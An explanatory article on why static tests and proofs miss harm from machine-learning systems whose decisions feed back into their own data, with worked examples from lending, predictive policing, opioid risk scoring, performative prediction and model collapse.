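# Testing and verifying machine-learning systems that change their own environment

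## What is a machine-learning system that changes its own environment?

A machine-learning system is a program that has been adjusted until its outputs fit a set of past examples, and whose outputs are then used to make decisions. Banks use such systems to approve loans, police forces to plan patrols, pharmacists to judge whether a patient may be misusing opioids, and websites to choose what people read next. These decisions affect the same people whose data the system takes in, so the data change. For example, police record more crime where they patrol, and readers click on what a site shows them.

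A machine-learning system changes its own environment when its outputs affect the environment that supplies its later inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. The environment is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs and that its decisions affect, including people. In an open loop, the outputs don't affect later inputs. For example, a program that forecasts rain from satellite pictures runs in an open loop because its forecasts don't change the weather.

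### The lending loop

Much of the research uses the example of a bank that lends with the help of a model. The model takes in an applicant's credit score and a few other facts and outputs the probability that the applicant will repay. If the probability is above a threshold, the bank grants the loan. The borrower's credit score then rises if they repay and falls if they default. When they apply again, the model takes in the new score.

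A refusal has a weak, indirect effect on the applicant's credit score, though accounts of this loop often simply have it lower the score as well. Lenders do not report refusals to the credit bureaus, according to Experian's *Does Getting Denied Credit Affect Your Credit Scores?*, but the inquiry that comes with applying can lower the score. According to myFICO's *Does Checking Your Credit Score Lower it?*, one extra inquiry lowers most people's scores by fewer than five points on a scale from 300 to 850, and it stops counting after a year. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), a study of lending, policing and opioid prescription, introduces the loop with a refusal lowering the score, and its worked example gives the mechanism as refused applicants trying other lenders and accumulating inquiries. This can happen, although the score groups together inquiries from a short spell of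 rate shopping.

Defaulting lowers a borrower's credit score. FICO, the company behind the score, simulated missed payments for five representative borrowers. All five lost a substantial number of points when a payment was 30 days late, and more at 90 days. Borrowers with clean files lost more than one with late payments already on record, and a newcomer with two accounts and two years of history lost even more.

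Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, put the borrower's side of this into one line. If a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), then a loan changes that person's score, on average, by

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the number of points gained on repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for default. She and colleagues tried gains of 8 to 20 points and penalties of 16 to 40. Take the top of both ranges, and the two terms cancel at a repayment probability of two thirds. Somebody with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose four points by getting the loan, so approval is not always the kind outcome. Refusal has no average effect on the score in this model. Its harm appears as a widening gap, because the people who do borrow and repay move up while the refused stay where they are.

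### The model, the bank and everything else

She et al. break the loop into five parts. This scheme grew out of *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops*, an earlier position paper by three of the same researchers (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023).

- M is the model. It turns input data into a prediction, here the probability of repayment.
- D is the decision-maker, which turns the prediction into a decision. In the example D is the bank with its threshold, but it could be a doctor reading a risk score off a screen.
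- Q is the set of states the environment can be in. One state q is a snapshot of the whole population, with everybody's score, income and so on, whether or not they ever apply for anything.
- S is the shift function. Given the present state and a decision, it returns the odds of each possible next state.
- P is the projection, which fixes how much of the state reaches the system.

In symbols, S : Q × D → Δ(Q), where Δ(Q) is the set of probability distributions over states and D now stands for the possible decisions. Each new state is a random draw, qₙ ~ S(qₙ₋₁, dₙ₋₁). For simplicity, the shift function in the 2023 version gave one fixed result for each state and decision. The later one is random because nobody knows exactly how people will respond to a decision. For lending, the researchers drew the change in credit score from one bell curve after an approval and from another after a refusal.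 Each curve's centre and width were adjustable. P is also random, since who applies depends on the economy, where people live and much else.

Here is one turn of the loop, with invented applicants. The bank approves anyone whose score is at least 600. In the starting state q₀, Ana has 610 points and Bruno has 590. P passes their scores and incomes to the bank, but not the fact that Ana's employer is about to close. M turns the data into two probabilities, and D approves Ana and refuses Bruno. S then produces the new state q₁. The employer closes, Ana defaults and loses 40 points, and Bruno loses four for the inquiry, which leaves them with 570 and 586. Six months later both apply again, and the bank refuses both, although the model hasn't been changed. If Ana had repaid and gained 20 points, she would have had 630 and received a second loan.

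The five letters also separate what the bank can change from what it can't. The bank can move its threshold overnight or swap one model for another, but it cannot decide how many points a borrower loses for defaulting, and it has little control over who applies. She and colleagues therefore list system parameters, which a developer sets, separately from environmental parameters, which a developer can at best observe. For testing, an environment model describes the environmental side, using rules, equations or a learned program to represent how the world responds to the system.

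### Drift, induced shift and changes to the system

A deployed system can start to behave differently after launch for three reasons, which people often confuse.

Drift is a change in the input data that would have happened without the system. For example, a recession increases defaults at every bank, including those that decide on loans by hand. Induced shift is a change caused by the system's own decisions. Ana's 40 points are induced shift because she could not have defaulted without the loan, even though the bank had nothing to do with her employer closing. Her lost income is drift. Both kinds of change can appear in one person's file in the same month.

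Researchers use different terms for the changes such a system causes. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call drift caused by a model's own predictions "performative" and drift that arises independently of the model "intrinsic". They note that an ordinary drift detector, which raises an alarm when the data change, cannot tell the two apart. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They had content recommendation in mind, where what a site displays can change its users' tastes or drive some of them away.

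*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) represents induced shift by writing the population that a lending policy θ produces as 𝒟(θ). If two banks open in identical towns but use different loan-approval thresholds, the towns will differ some years later. Loans can help or harm borrowers, since a loan may pay for professional training that leads to a raise, or may become a debt the borrower cannot repay.

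The remaining source is change in the system itself. The bank may retrain M on last year's loans, which gives it a new model with the same name. An agent built on a language model can change without retraining. If it saves notes about finished tasks in a memory and reads them before later tasks, it will act differently in June than in January, although its weights (the numbers set by training) are the same.

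Whether a system changes is independent of whether it is in a closed loop. The rain forecaster may be retrained every month on new weather data and still have no influence on the rain. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an open-loop system with memory. Ana's bank had a closed loop around a model that didn't change. Many real systems have both a changing model and a closed loop, so each retraining uses data that earlier versions of the model helped to produce.

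### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

Reinforcing feedback enlarges a change on each pass through the loop, and balancing feedback shrinks it. Suppose something lowers a group's average score by ten points. After ten passes, that gap will be about 26 points if each pass makes it 10% larger, or about 3.5 points if each pass makes it 10% smaller.

Control engineers build balancing feedback on purpose, as in a thermostat that switches the heating on or off to keep a room at its set temperature. In machine learning, the trouble mostly comes from feedback loops that nobody designed. In predictive policing, police send more officers to a neighbourhood in response to a forecast, the officers make more arrests there, and the arrest records raise the next forecast. Biswas and colleagues describe a similar risk in NarxCare, software that gives patients in the United States an overdose risk score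 from 000 to 999. People's metabolic rates can differ by a factor of up to 17, so some patients may get a smaller dose than they need. A patient in pain tries a second doctor or pays cash at another pharmacy. The software can count this as a sign of danger and raise the score, so the next doctor prescribes less.

Some loops instead weaken the pattern the system has learned. When fraudsters notice that a detector catches one trick, they move on to another, so that kind of fraud becomes rarer in the data. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a self-defeating loop. The operator has to keep retraining the detector to catch the new tricks.

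Pagan and colleagues warn that reinforcing feedback isn't always unstable and balancing feedback isn't always safe. A borrower who keeps repaying loans keeps gaining credit-score points and getting more loans, which is reinforcing feedback, but the score can't rise above 850, and limits like this can stabilize the loop. A balancing loop can correct too strongly or too late, overshoot, and oscillate. They prefer to ask whether the whole loop settles and, if so, whether the outcome is acceptable.

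### Where the decision feeds back in

Saying that a system has a feedback loop is vague, because a decision can affect the process that produced it at several points. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on the subject and sorted the loops by which part of the process the decision changes. They found five kinds, and lending can have all of them at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending |
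|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A loan makes the borrower better or worse able to repay |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A default lowers the credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| ML model | The data for the next training run | The bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to |

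The individual and feature loops differ in whether the person changes or only the person's record, though the papers do not always distinguish them. An applicant who opens several credit lines to look better on paper has changed only the record, which makes this a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues call strategic loops like this one adversarial.

A bank can use the table to see which feedback loops would remain if it never retrained its model. The ML model loop would disappear, and usually the outcome loop too, because an outcome normally has to re-enter the training data to close a loop. The sampling, individual and feature loops would continue.

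Feedback loops can cause harm, but they can also correct errors. In a toy simulation of a video recommender with 1,000 users, Pagan and colleagues let users leave when the site had nothing to recommend to them, and made newcomers more likely to resemble the existing users. The less interested of two groups fell from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps. In another run, the feedback affected only the site's measurements of its users' interests, which were initially too low for one group. The loop corrected this error because every recommendation produced a new, accurate observation.

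Software engineers had encountered this problem by 2015, when *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, listed feedback loops among the maintenance problems that build up in quickly built systems. The paper calls the result "analysis debt", because it becomes hard to predict, before release, what a model will do. It calls a loop direct when a model influences its own future training data, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the world, as the trading models of two investment firms might. Two banks that use the same credit files would also form a hidden loop, since a borrower's default at one lowers the score that the other's model uses.

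### Tests, proofs, traces and horizons

Testing a system means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. A static test does this for a fixed system on a fixed set or distribution of inputs. For example, the bank sets aside 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows and counts how many the model predicts correctly. Most techniques in software testing and verification are static because, as Biswas and colleagues put it, they deal with the system as it is.

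What "ought to" happen needs writing down, and a specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. One common specification for lenders is demographic parity, which requires the approval rates of two groups a and b to differ by less than some small number ε:

|P[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] − P[Ŷ = 1 | A = b]| < ε

Here Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves, and A is the applicant's group. The formula describes a single moment. A specification can also cover a period, for instance by requiring the gap to stay below five percentage points every month for the next three years.

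Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the model covers. Here "model" means a mathematical description of the system, not the trained program M. Testing the system on 10,000 loans doesn't guarantee that it will handle the next one correctly, but a proof can cover every score from 300 to 850 if the model matches the real system.

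A trace is a step-by-step record of one run of the system and its environment together. At each step, She and colleagues store a snapshot of the inputs, the prediction, the decision and the state of the environment, so a run of k steps gives a trace ⟨s₁, s₂, …, sₖ⟩. Ana and Bruno's two applications make a trace of length two. Because the shift function is random, the same bank with the same applicants can produce many different traces, including one in which Ana keeps her job.

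The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a test or proof covers. Liu and colleagues chose a horizon of a single round of lending because designers usually know when a system will next be evaluated and perhaps redesigned. They added that the model can mathematically be applied repeatedly, but that over longer periods changes in the wider economy (drift) might well outweigh the effects of the bank's decisions (induced shift).

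## Why do ordinary tests and proofs miss harm that builds up over time?

Biswas and colleagues argued in 2023 that most testing and verification deals with a system as it is, not as it may become. They worried that the effects of a feedback loop build up gradually, so the harm may not appear until the system has been in use for a long time. Their paper doesn't go through the techniques one by one to support its claim about testing and verification. Each common technique gives a real guarantee, but the guarantee depends on an assumption that a feedback loop can make false.

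### What the usual methods guarantee

The most common check is the held-out test, like the bank's count of correct predictions on the old loans it set aside. It estimates the expected loss of a model f, meaning its average error, on the original data 𝒟₀:

L₀(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) ~ 𝒟₀

Here x is an applicant's data, y is what the applicant went on to do, and ℓ measures the error. After t rounds of decisions, the bank needs to know the expected loss on the data that exist by then:

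Lₜ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) ~ 𝒟ₜ(d₀, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁)

The data at time t, 𝒟ₜ, depend on every decision the system has already made. With 10,000 old loans, a bank can estimate its error rate on the initial data, 𝒟₀, to within about one percentage point. A million old loans would shrink that margin but would not bring the estimate closer to Lₜ, the error rate on 𝒟ₜ.

Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of applicants with high credit scores and 20% of those with low scores. If 80% of applicants have high scores, the overall error rate is 8%. If defaults on the bank's own loans then shift the mix to half high and half low, the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though neither the program nor its accuracy within each group has changed.

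Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, noted that test data usually don't fully represent future data, and gave this as a reason to keep testing after release. With induced shift, the future data also depend on which model the bank releases. Two candidates with the same L₀ can therefore have very different Lₜ, and the held-out test provides no basis for choosing between them.

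Regression tests check that a new version of a program still gives the expected answers to a set of stored cases. They assume that those answers remain correct. A stored case might pair a credit score of 610 with the answer "will repay". After two years of careless lending, many people with that score may have dropped to it by defaulting, and a model that reproduces the stored answer will pass the test but misjudge them. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, also reports that expected answers become outdated as a system continues to learn.

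Coverage measures show how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a neural network's units that at least one test input activates. Other measures divide the possible inputs into regions and count how many the tests reach. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), tests based on a network's internal structure can point to systematic errors. But these measures usually count inputs one at a time. A test set for a lending model could activate every unit and include every band of credit scores without containing an applicant who comes back after a default.

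### Proofs about a fixed network

At VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that verify neural networks, each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. A typical problem concerns robustness, where the tool has to prove that small changes to an input x leave the network's answer unchanged:

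for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) gives the same class as f(x)

A fairness proof can have the same form. It might show that f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of applicants who differ only in their group.

These proofs hold for every input in the stated region, however common or rare it becomes, so they stay valid under some shifts that would make a held-out test unreliable. If nobody changes the weights, the fairness proof will still be true in ten years, but it may not be much use by then. If defaults have lowered one group's scores, the network will still treat equal scores equally while approving fewer and fewer people from that group.

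Retraining removes even this guarantee, because a proof about January's network doesn't apply to February's. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues defend the heavy resources verification requires by arguing that it only has to be done once unless the model changes. A lender that retrains every month would have to repeat the verification every month. Dolcetti and colleagues also point out that the contest's networks have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

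### The assumption about the world

Requirements engineers, who study how to state what software is for, have a formula that shows where these guarantees are weak. According to Zave's *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, she and Michael Jackson started on the problem with a paper in 1992. They later condensed their results, together with Carl and Elsa Gunter, into *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). The central relation is

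W, S ⊢ R

W is a set of assumptions about the world. S is the program's specification (not the lending loop's shift function). R is the requirement, which is what people want to be true of the world once the program is running. The symbol ⊢ means that W and S together imply R.

For a lender, the three parts could be:

- W: two groups of applicants have the same distribution of credit scores.
- S: the program approves everybody with a score of at least 600.
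- R: the two groups' approval rates differ by less than five percentage points.

The proof takes one line, since equal distributions and one threshold give equal approval rates. Now suppose a large employer closes in the area where one group lives, and many people in that group default on loans from this bank. Their scores fall and W becomes false. The program still meets S and the proof is still valid, but the approval rates differ by far more than five points.

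Zave and Jackson's definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces, describe domain knowledge as what is true of the environment "without or in spite of the machine". In a closed loop, a statement can meet the first condition and fail the second. "The groups have equal scores" might be true without the bank's program but stop being true because of it. "A default lowers a borrower's score by 40 points" stays true in spite of the program, because it describes how the environment responds. A W built from statements about responses can therefore stay true in a closed loop, but in practice people tend to fill W with facts about the present.

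Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to programs written by AI agents in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. Even a flawless proof covers only the conditions in its model of the environment, and they note that deploying a program may change how users behave.

### Two districts with equal crime

A system can spoil its own test data. In a simple example, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records contain 60 incidents from district A and 40 from district B. Each day, the police send their patrol to the district with more records. The patrol logs 10 incidents wherever it goes, and nobody logs anything in the other district.

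| Day | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records | A's share of crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 50% |
| 30 | 360 | 40 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 1,060 | 40 | 96% | 50% |

Suppose the police test the model by checking whether recorded incidents occurred in the district it picks. Before launch, 60 of the 100 old records are from A, so picking A scores 60%. After 30 days, all 300 new records are from A, so picking A scores 100%. Over the same period, the error in A's estimated share of crime grows from 10 percentage points to 40. Collecting more records in the same way would make the score look more reliable without reducing this error.

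### The urn model

The patrol in this example never visits B, so the result is rather easy to get. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a milder rule that sends the officer to each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. They represented the records as an urn of balls, red for district A and black for B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, one more ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

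When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. The long-run share is a random draw from the beta distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the average long-run share is 60%, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 70%. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

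When the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. If λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, then the chance that the next new ball is red is

n_Aλ_A / (n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B)

The record counts and the crime rates multiply, so a difference in crime counts twice, through the number of visits and through what officers find on them. Ensign and colleagues prove that with crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits going to B in the urn model approaches 100% with probability 1. A correct division would give B about 52% of the visits.

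That theorem describes the limit, which can take impractically long to reach. Ignoring chance, the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. From an even start, B's share would reach 90% only after A's records had multiplied about 3.5 billion times. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records are discarded. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using estimated drug-use rates for two districts of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. The urn moved towards sending every patrol to the district with the higher estimated rate, although the correct share was 56.7%.

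Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the patrol went. If those reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own finds, the formula for the 10% and 11% districts gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, which is still too high, but only by about one percentage point.

The police can correct this by discarding some of the incidents the officer finds. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and B on the other 10%, they discard 90% of the incidents found in A and 10% of those found in B. When crime is equal in both areas, A then adds an average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of a day's usual finds to the records each day, and B adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so both records grow at the same rate. With this correction, the urn converges to the true proportions. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial patrol program, the same filter brought the forecasts close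 to the right ratio without changing the program.

The remedy works only if every district gets some patrols. Under the strict rule in the table, the police would discard all their records from A and still have none from B. The remedy also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues concede that it might fail otherwise.

### Harm that is slow, unrecorded or permanent

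A bank could repeat its tests every month and still miss a slow change. Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates starts at zero and widens by 0.2 percentage points a month. A test on 5,000 applicants from each group measures the gap to within about two points, so it can't detect the change from one month to the next. The gap takes 25 months to reach a five-point limit, and the bank meets its requirement until then. A line fitted through the first twelve results would probably reveal the rise, but the bank has no reason to fit one if the requirement applies to each month separately. Biswas and colleagues therefore want requirements about how a system evolves, with limits that can change over time. They add that even experts in a field may not know which harms to write requirements for.

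Some errors never enter the data. As examples, Ensign and colleagues name lenders, who see repayment only from their own borrowers; employers, who see the performance only of people they hire; and courts, which learn about reoffending only from released prisoners. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. Its model was right about 90% of the people it approved. It could have been right about any number of the 400 it refused, so its accuracy on all applicants lies somewhere between 54% and 94%. More data on approved applicants won't narrow that range. The bank would have to lend to some people the model rejects, just as the police would have to patrol the quieter district, and some of those people would default.

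Developers can fix an ordinary bug by going back to the previous version, but going back to an earlier lending model doesn't restore the credit scores of people who have defaulted. In the patrol example, suppose the police notice the problem on day 30 and start dividing their time equally, logging five incidents a day in each district. A's share of the records would take another 280 days to fall from 90% to 55%. The opioid patients whom Biswas and colleagues describe may go through months of untreated pain, which correcting a risk score later can't undo. This is why Biswas and colleagues favour analysis before release over repair afterwards.

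### Methods that can express time

Formal methods can deal with change. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A bank can use it to write G(gap < 0.05), which requires the approval gap to stay below five percentage points at every step. In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of a mathematical model of the system for one that violates such a formula. Control theory has always dealt with closed loops. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that much of the theory of dynamical systems concerns how closing the loop changes a system's properties, sometimes for the better.

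Engineers use these methods on real machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris whose developers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with precise rules about time. Another team used model checking on the decision rules of a household robot. But the report also lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main remaining challenges. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which deals with machines that steer by camera, states, "The main obstacle is modeling the environment."

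Verification lacks a model of the environment more than it lacks a logic. An engineer who wants to prove something about a robot can start from the laws of motion. A bank has no such law for how applicants respond to a refusal, and it cannot prove G(gap < 0.05) without some description of what they will do. Biswas and colleagues partly grant this when they say that systems engineers, control engineers and social scientists have studied feedback extensively, while software engineers have mostly neglected it.

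### Does the 2023 claim still hold?

The 2023 claim still describes common practice well. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that about 120 of the 144 papers they examined were about testing supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Only one was about testing reinforcement learning, where a program's actions affect what it encounters next. Recent work has not closed that gap. Dolcetti and colleagues complain that researchers verify models but seldom whole systems, and the problems at VNN-COMP 2025 concern networks in an open loop. The claim does need the word "most", because several of the competing tools can also analyse a network that controls a moving machine.

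Researchers now acknowledge that systems change after release. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls certification based only on a snapshot before deployment "poorly matched" to the life of such systems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) asks for monitoring and periodic retesting. But it describes the problem as shifting operating conditions and models that learn, which covers drift and retraining but not a system that causes the shift. Repeating the patrol test every week would satisfy the call for retesting, but the model would pass every time.

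Using a model of the environment raises a similar difficulty, because developers have to know how far the model is from the real environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) observes that current estimates of this error often assume fixed data, but the data changes as the agent's behaviour changes. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that a model of an open and changing world includes everything relevant, because each added detail raises the same question about the larger model. Their exception is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, for which an engineer can list all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

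## When can mathematics predict where repeated retraining leads?

When a bank repeatedly retrains its model, a theory called performative prediction can sometimes predict whether the sequence of models will settle. The theory requires a limit on how strongly the data respond when the model changes, but not a full description of how applicants behave.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Here θ stands for the model's weights and, as with the two banks in identical towns, 𝒟(θ) is the distribution of the data once people have responded to θ.

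The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. For any two models θ and φ,

W₁(𝒟(θ), 𝒟(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

Repeated risk minimisation is the formal name for ordinary retraining. The developer deploys θₜ, collects data from 𝒟(θₜ), and picks the next model θₜ₊₁ to have the lowest average loss on those data. Two kinds of model matter here:

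- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would produce.

Retraining can only look for the first kind, because each round treats the latest data as given.

### When retraining settles

Retraining converges to a stable point if ε < γ/β, where γ and β describe the loss. Training minimizes the average loss, and the slope is zero at the minimum. When the model moves one unit, the slope changes by at least γ, the strong convexity, so a large γ means a sharply defined minimum. When a data point moves one unit, the slope changes by at most β, the smoothness. So if the data move one unit, the minimum moves by at most β/γ.

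Now follow a change once round the loop. If two models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, and the models retrained on those data differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives this as

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

where G(θ) is the model that retraining produces after θ. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the model closer to a single stable point, wherever it started. Perdomo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary as well as sufficient. That means no looser limit on ε would work for every system, though a particular system may settle anyway.

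Convergence can be slow. With a factor of 0.5, four rounds cut the distance to the stable point by more than 90%. With a factor of 0.99, a 90% cut takes about 229 rounds, or 19 years of monthly retraining.

### One test result, two futures

For example, suppose a model consists of one number, θ, which predicts the average of some quantity. The quantity has variance 1 and mean 1 + εθ, so its mean rises with the prediction. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches the same limit for a similar bell-curve example.

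Before launch there is no prediction to respond to, so the mean is 1. The developer fits θ = 1 and measures a squared error of 1 on held-out data, whatever ε is. The table shows what happens after launch.

| Round | Prediction, ε = 0.5 | Error in use | Prediction, ε = 1.1 | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 2.1 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.02 | 3.31 | 2.77 |
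| 10 | 1.998 | 1.00 | 15.94 | 7.73 |

The predictions approach 2 when ε = 0.5 but grow without limit when ε = 1.1. A stable point exists in the second case, at −10, but retraining moves the predictions away from it.

As with the patrol model, repeating the static test doesn't distinguish the two futures. In both, the error on held-out data from the latest batch is exactly 1 at every round. The errors differ only after deployment, when the quantity has moved again.

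The response can also be negative, meaning that a higher prediction lowers the outcome. With a response of −0.5, the predictions go 1, 0.5, 0.75 and eventually settle at two thirds. With −1.1, the balancing feedback corrects too strongly, and the predictions go 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.22, in ever wider swings.

### A stable end point can be harmful

The same arithmetic can describe a lender that charges more interest when it predicts more defaults. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default anyway, and the higher interest causes additional defaults equal to half the predicted rate. With retraining, the predictions rise from 10% to 15% to 17.5% and approach 20%. A model that predicts 20% is then perfectly calibrated, because 20% of borrowers do default, although half of those defaults would not have happened without the model.

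If the interest adds 1.1 times the predicted rate, the prediction reaches 95% in the seventh round and then stops at 100%, because a default rate can't go higher. This loop settles although it breaks the convergence condition, and it settles at the worst possible outcome. (A real bank would have stopped lending long before.)

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) gives a reason the theory misses this kind of harm. Perdomo and colleagues compare deployed models with one another, and their framework has no term for the case where no model is used. Their comparison therefore omits the 10% default rate without the lender's model.

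A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that the optimal model's error is never higher than the stable model's and can be lower. In the one-number example with ε = 0.5, if higher predictions also make outcomes more variable, so that the variance is 1 + θ²/4, retraining still leads to a prediction of 2, where the error is 2. A prediction of 1 would have an error of only 1.5 because outcomes would vary less, but the next round of retraining would move away from it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can reach a stable point of nearly minimal loss under suitable conditions. However, their loss measures prediction error, so a borrower's default adds nothing to it if the model predicted the default.

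### The hidden-feedback-loop model

Performative prediction needs a well-behaved loss. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, start from weaker assumptions. They describe the data at step t by a probability density fₜ and write

fₜ₊₁ = Tₜ(fₜ)

The evolution map Tₜ covers one full cycle of the loop: drawing training data, fitting the model, making predictions and mixing some of those predictions back into the data. The map may be random or discontinuous, and it may change from step to step.

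Their main theorem concerns the model's errors, the differences between recorded and predicted values. Let n be the number of values predicted at once and g a fixed function with a finite integral. Suppose the density of the errors always stays below ψₜⁿ|g(ψₜx)|. If ψₜ grows without limit, the errors concentrate at zero, which the researchers call a positive feedback loop. If ψₜ shrinks to zero, the errors spread out without limit, which they call a negative feedback loop. The second name is confusing because negative feedback usually reduces errors. The vanishing errors in a positive loop aren't a good sign either, since they occur because the recorded values are increasingly the model's own predictions.

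The researchers tested this with linear regression on two artificial datasets of 2,000 rows. At each step they took a row and, with probability p, replaced its true value with the model's prediction plus noise whose variance was s times the model's squared error. In the sliding-window experiment, the model started with 600 rows, and each of the 1,400 steps added a new row and removed the oldest. In the sampling experiment, new values replaced old ones within the full dataset, which allowed up to 30,000 steps.

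Both experiments produced all the outcomes in the theory. When every new value was a prediction (p = 1), the errors shrank towards zero if the predictions had no noise (s = 0) and kept spreading if they had a lot of noise (s = 3). When only a tenth of the values were predictions (p = 0.1, s = 0.9), the errors hardly changed.

Testers would most like to use a short run to predict a long one. Veprikov and colleagues prove that, for evolution maps that only stretch or squeeze the original density, the rule is the same at every step exactly when ψₜ = aᵗ for some number a. The logarithm of ψₜ then follows a straight line, which a tester can extend to predict later steps. Such lines fit the results of the sampling experiment well, but not those of the sliding-window experiment. Some sampling runs, however, had two straight pieces with different slopes, so extending the first would have given the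 wrong answer. The slope may have changed because the predictions had by then replaced all the original data.

The theorem is more useful for classifying loops than for forecasting them. Its condition covers ψₜ at every future step, so a developer can't check it before release without some other way to predict ψₜ. The experiments also assume that users follow the model at a constant rate, which the researchers call a strong simplification.

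### Models trained on their own output

Generative models, which produce text or images, can enter a similar loop when their output is used to train later models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), this recursive training gradually removes variety and rare cases (the tails) from the data.

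Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words and a model generates 1,000 words for its successor, there is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear. A successor trained only on that text cannot learn the word, so the loss is permanent.

The one-number example also fits this case. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of samples that the previous generation produced. Each new batch is centred on the previous estimate, so ε is exactly 1 and earlier errors do not shrink. The sampling errors add up, and after 100 generations the variance of the estimate is 100 times its first value. If 10% of every batch is fresh real data, ε falls to 0.9 and the variance levels off at about 5.3 times its first value.

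Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proposed keeping all the earlier data, real and synthetic, and adding each new batch to the pile. In the averaging example, the tenth batch is then only a tenth of the data and shifts the estimate by only a tenth of its own error. The variance can't exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its first value, even though the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating data prevents the test error from diverging in linear regression. It also cites researchers who found that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and others who argue that accumulation only delays it.

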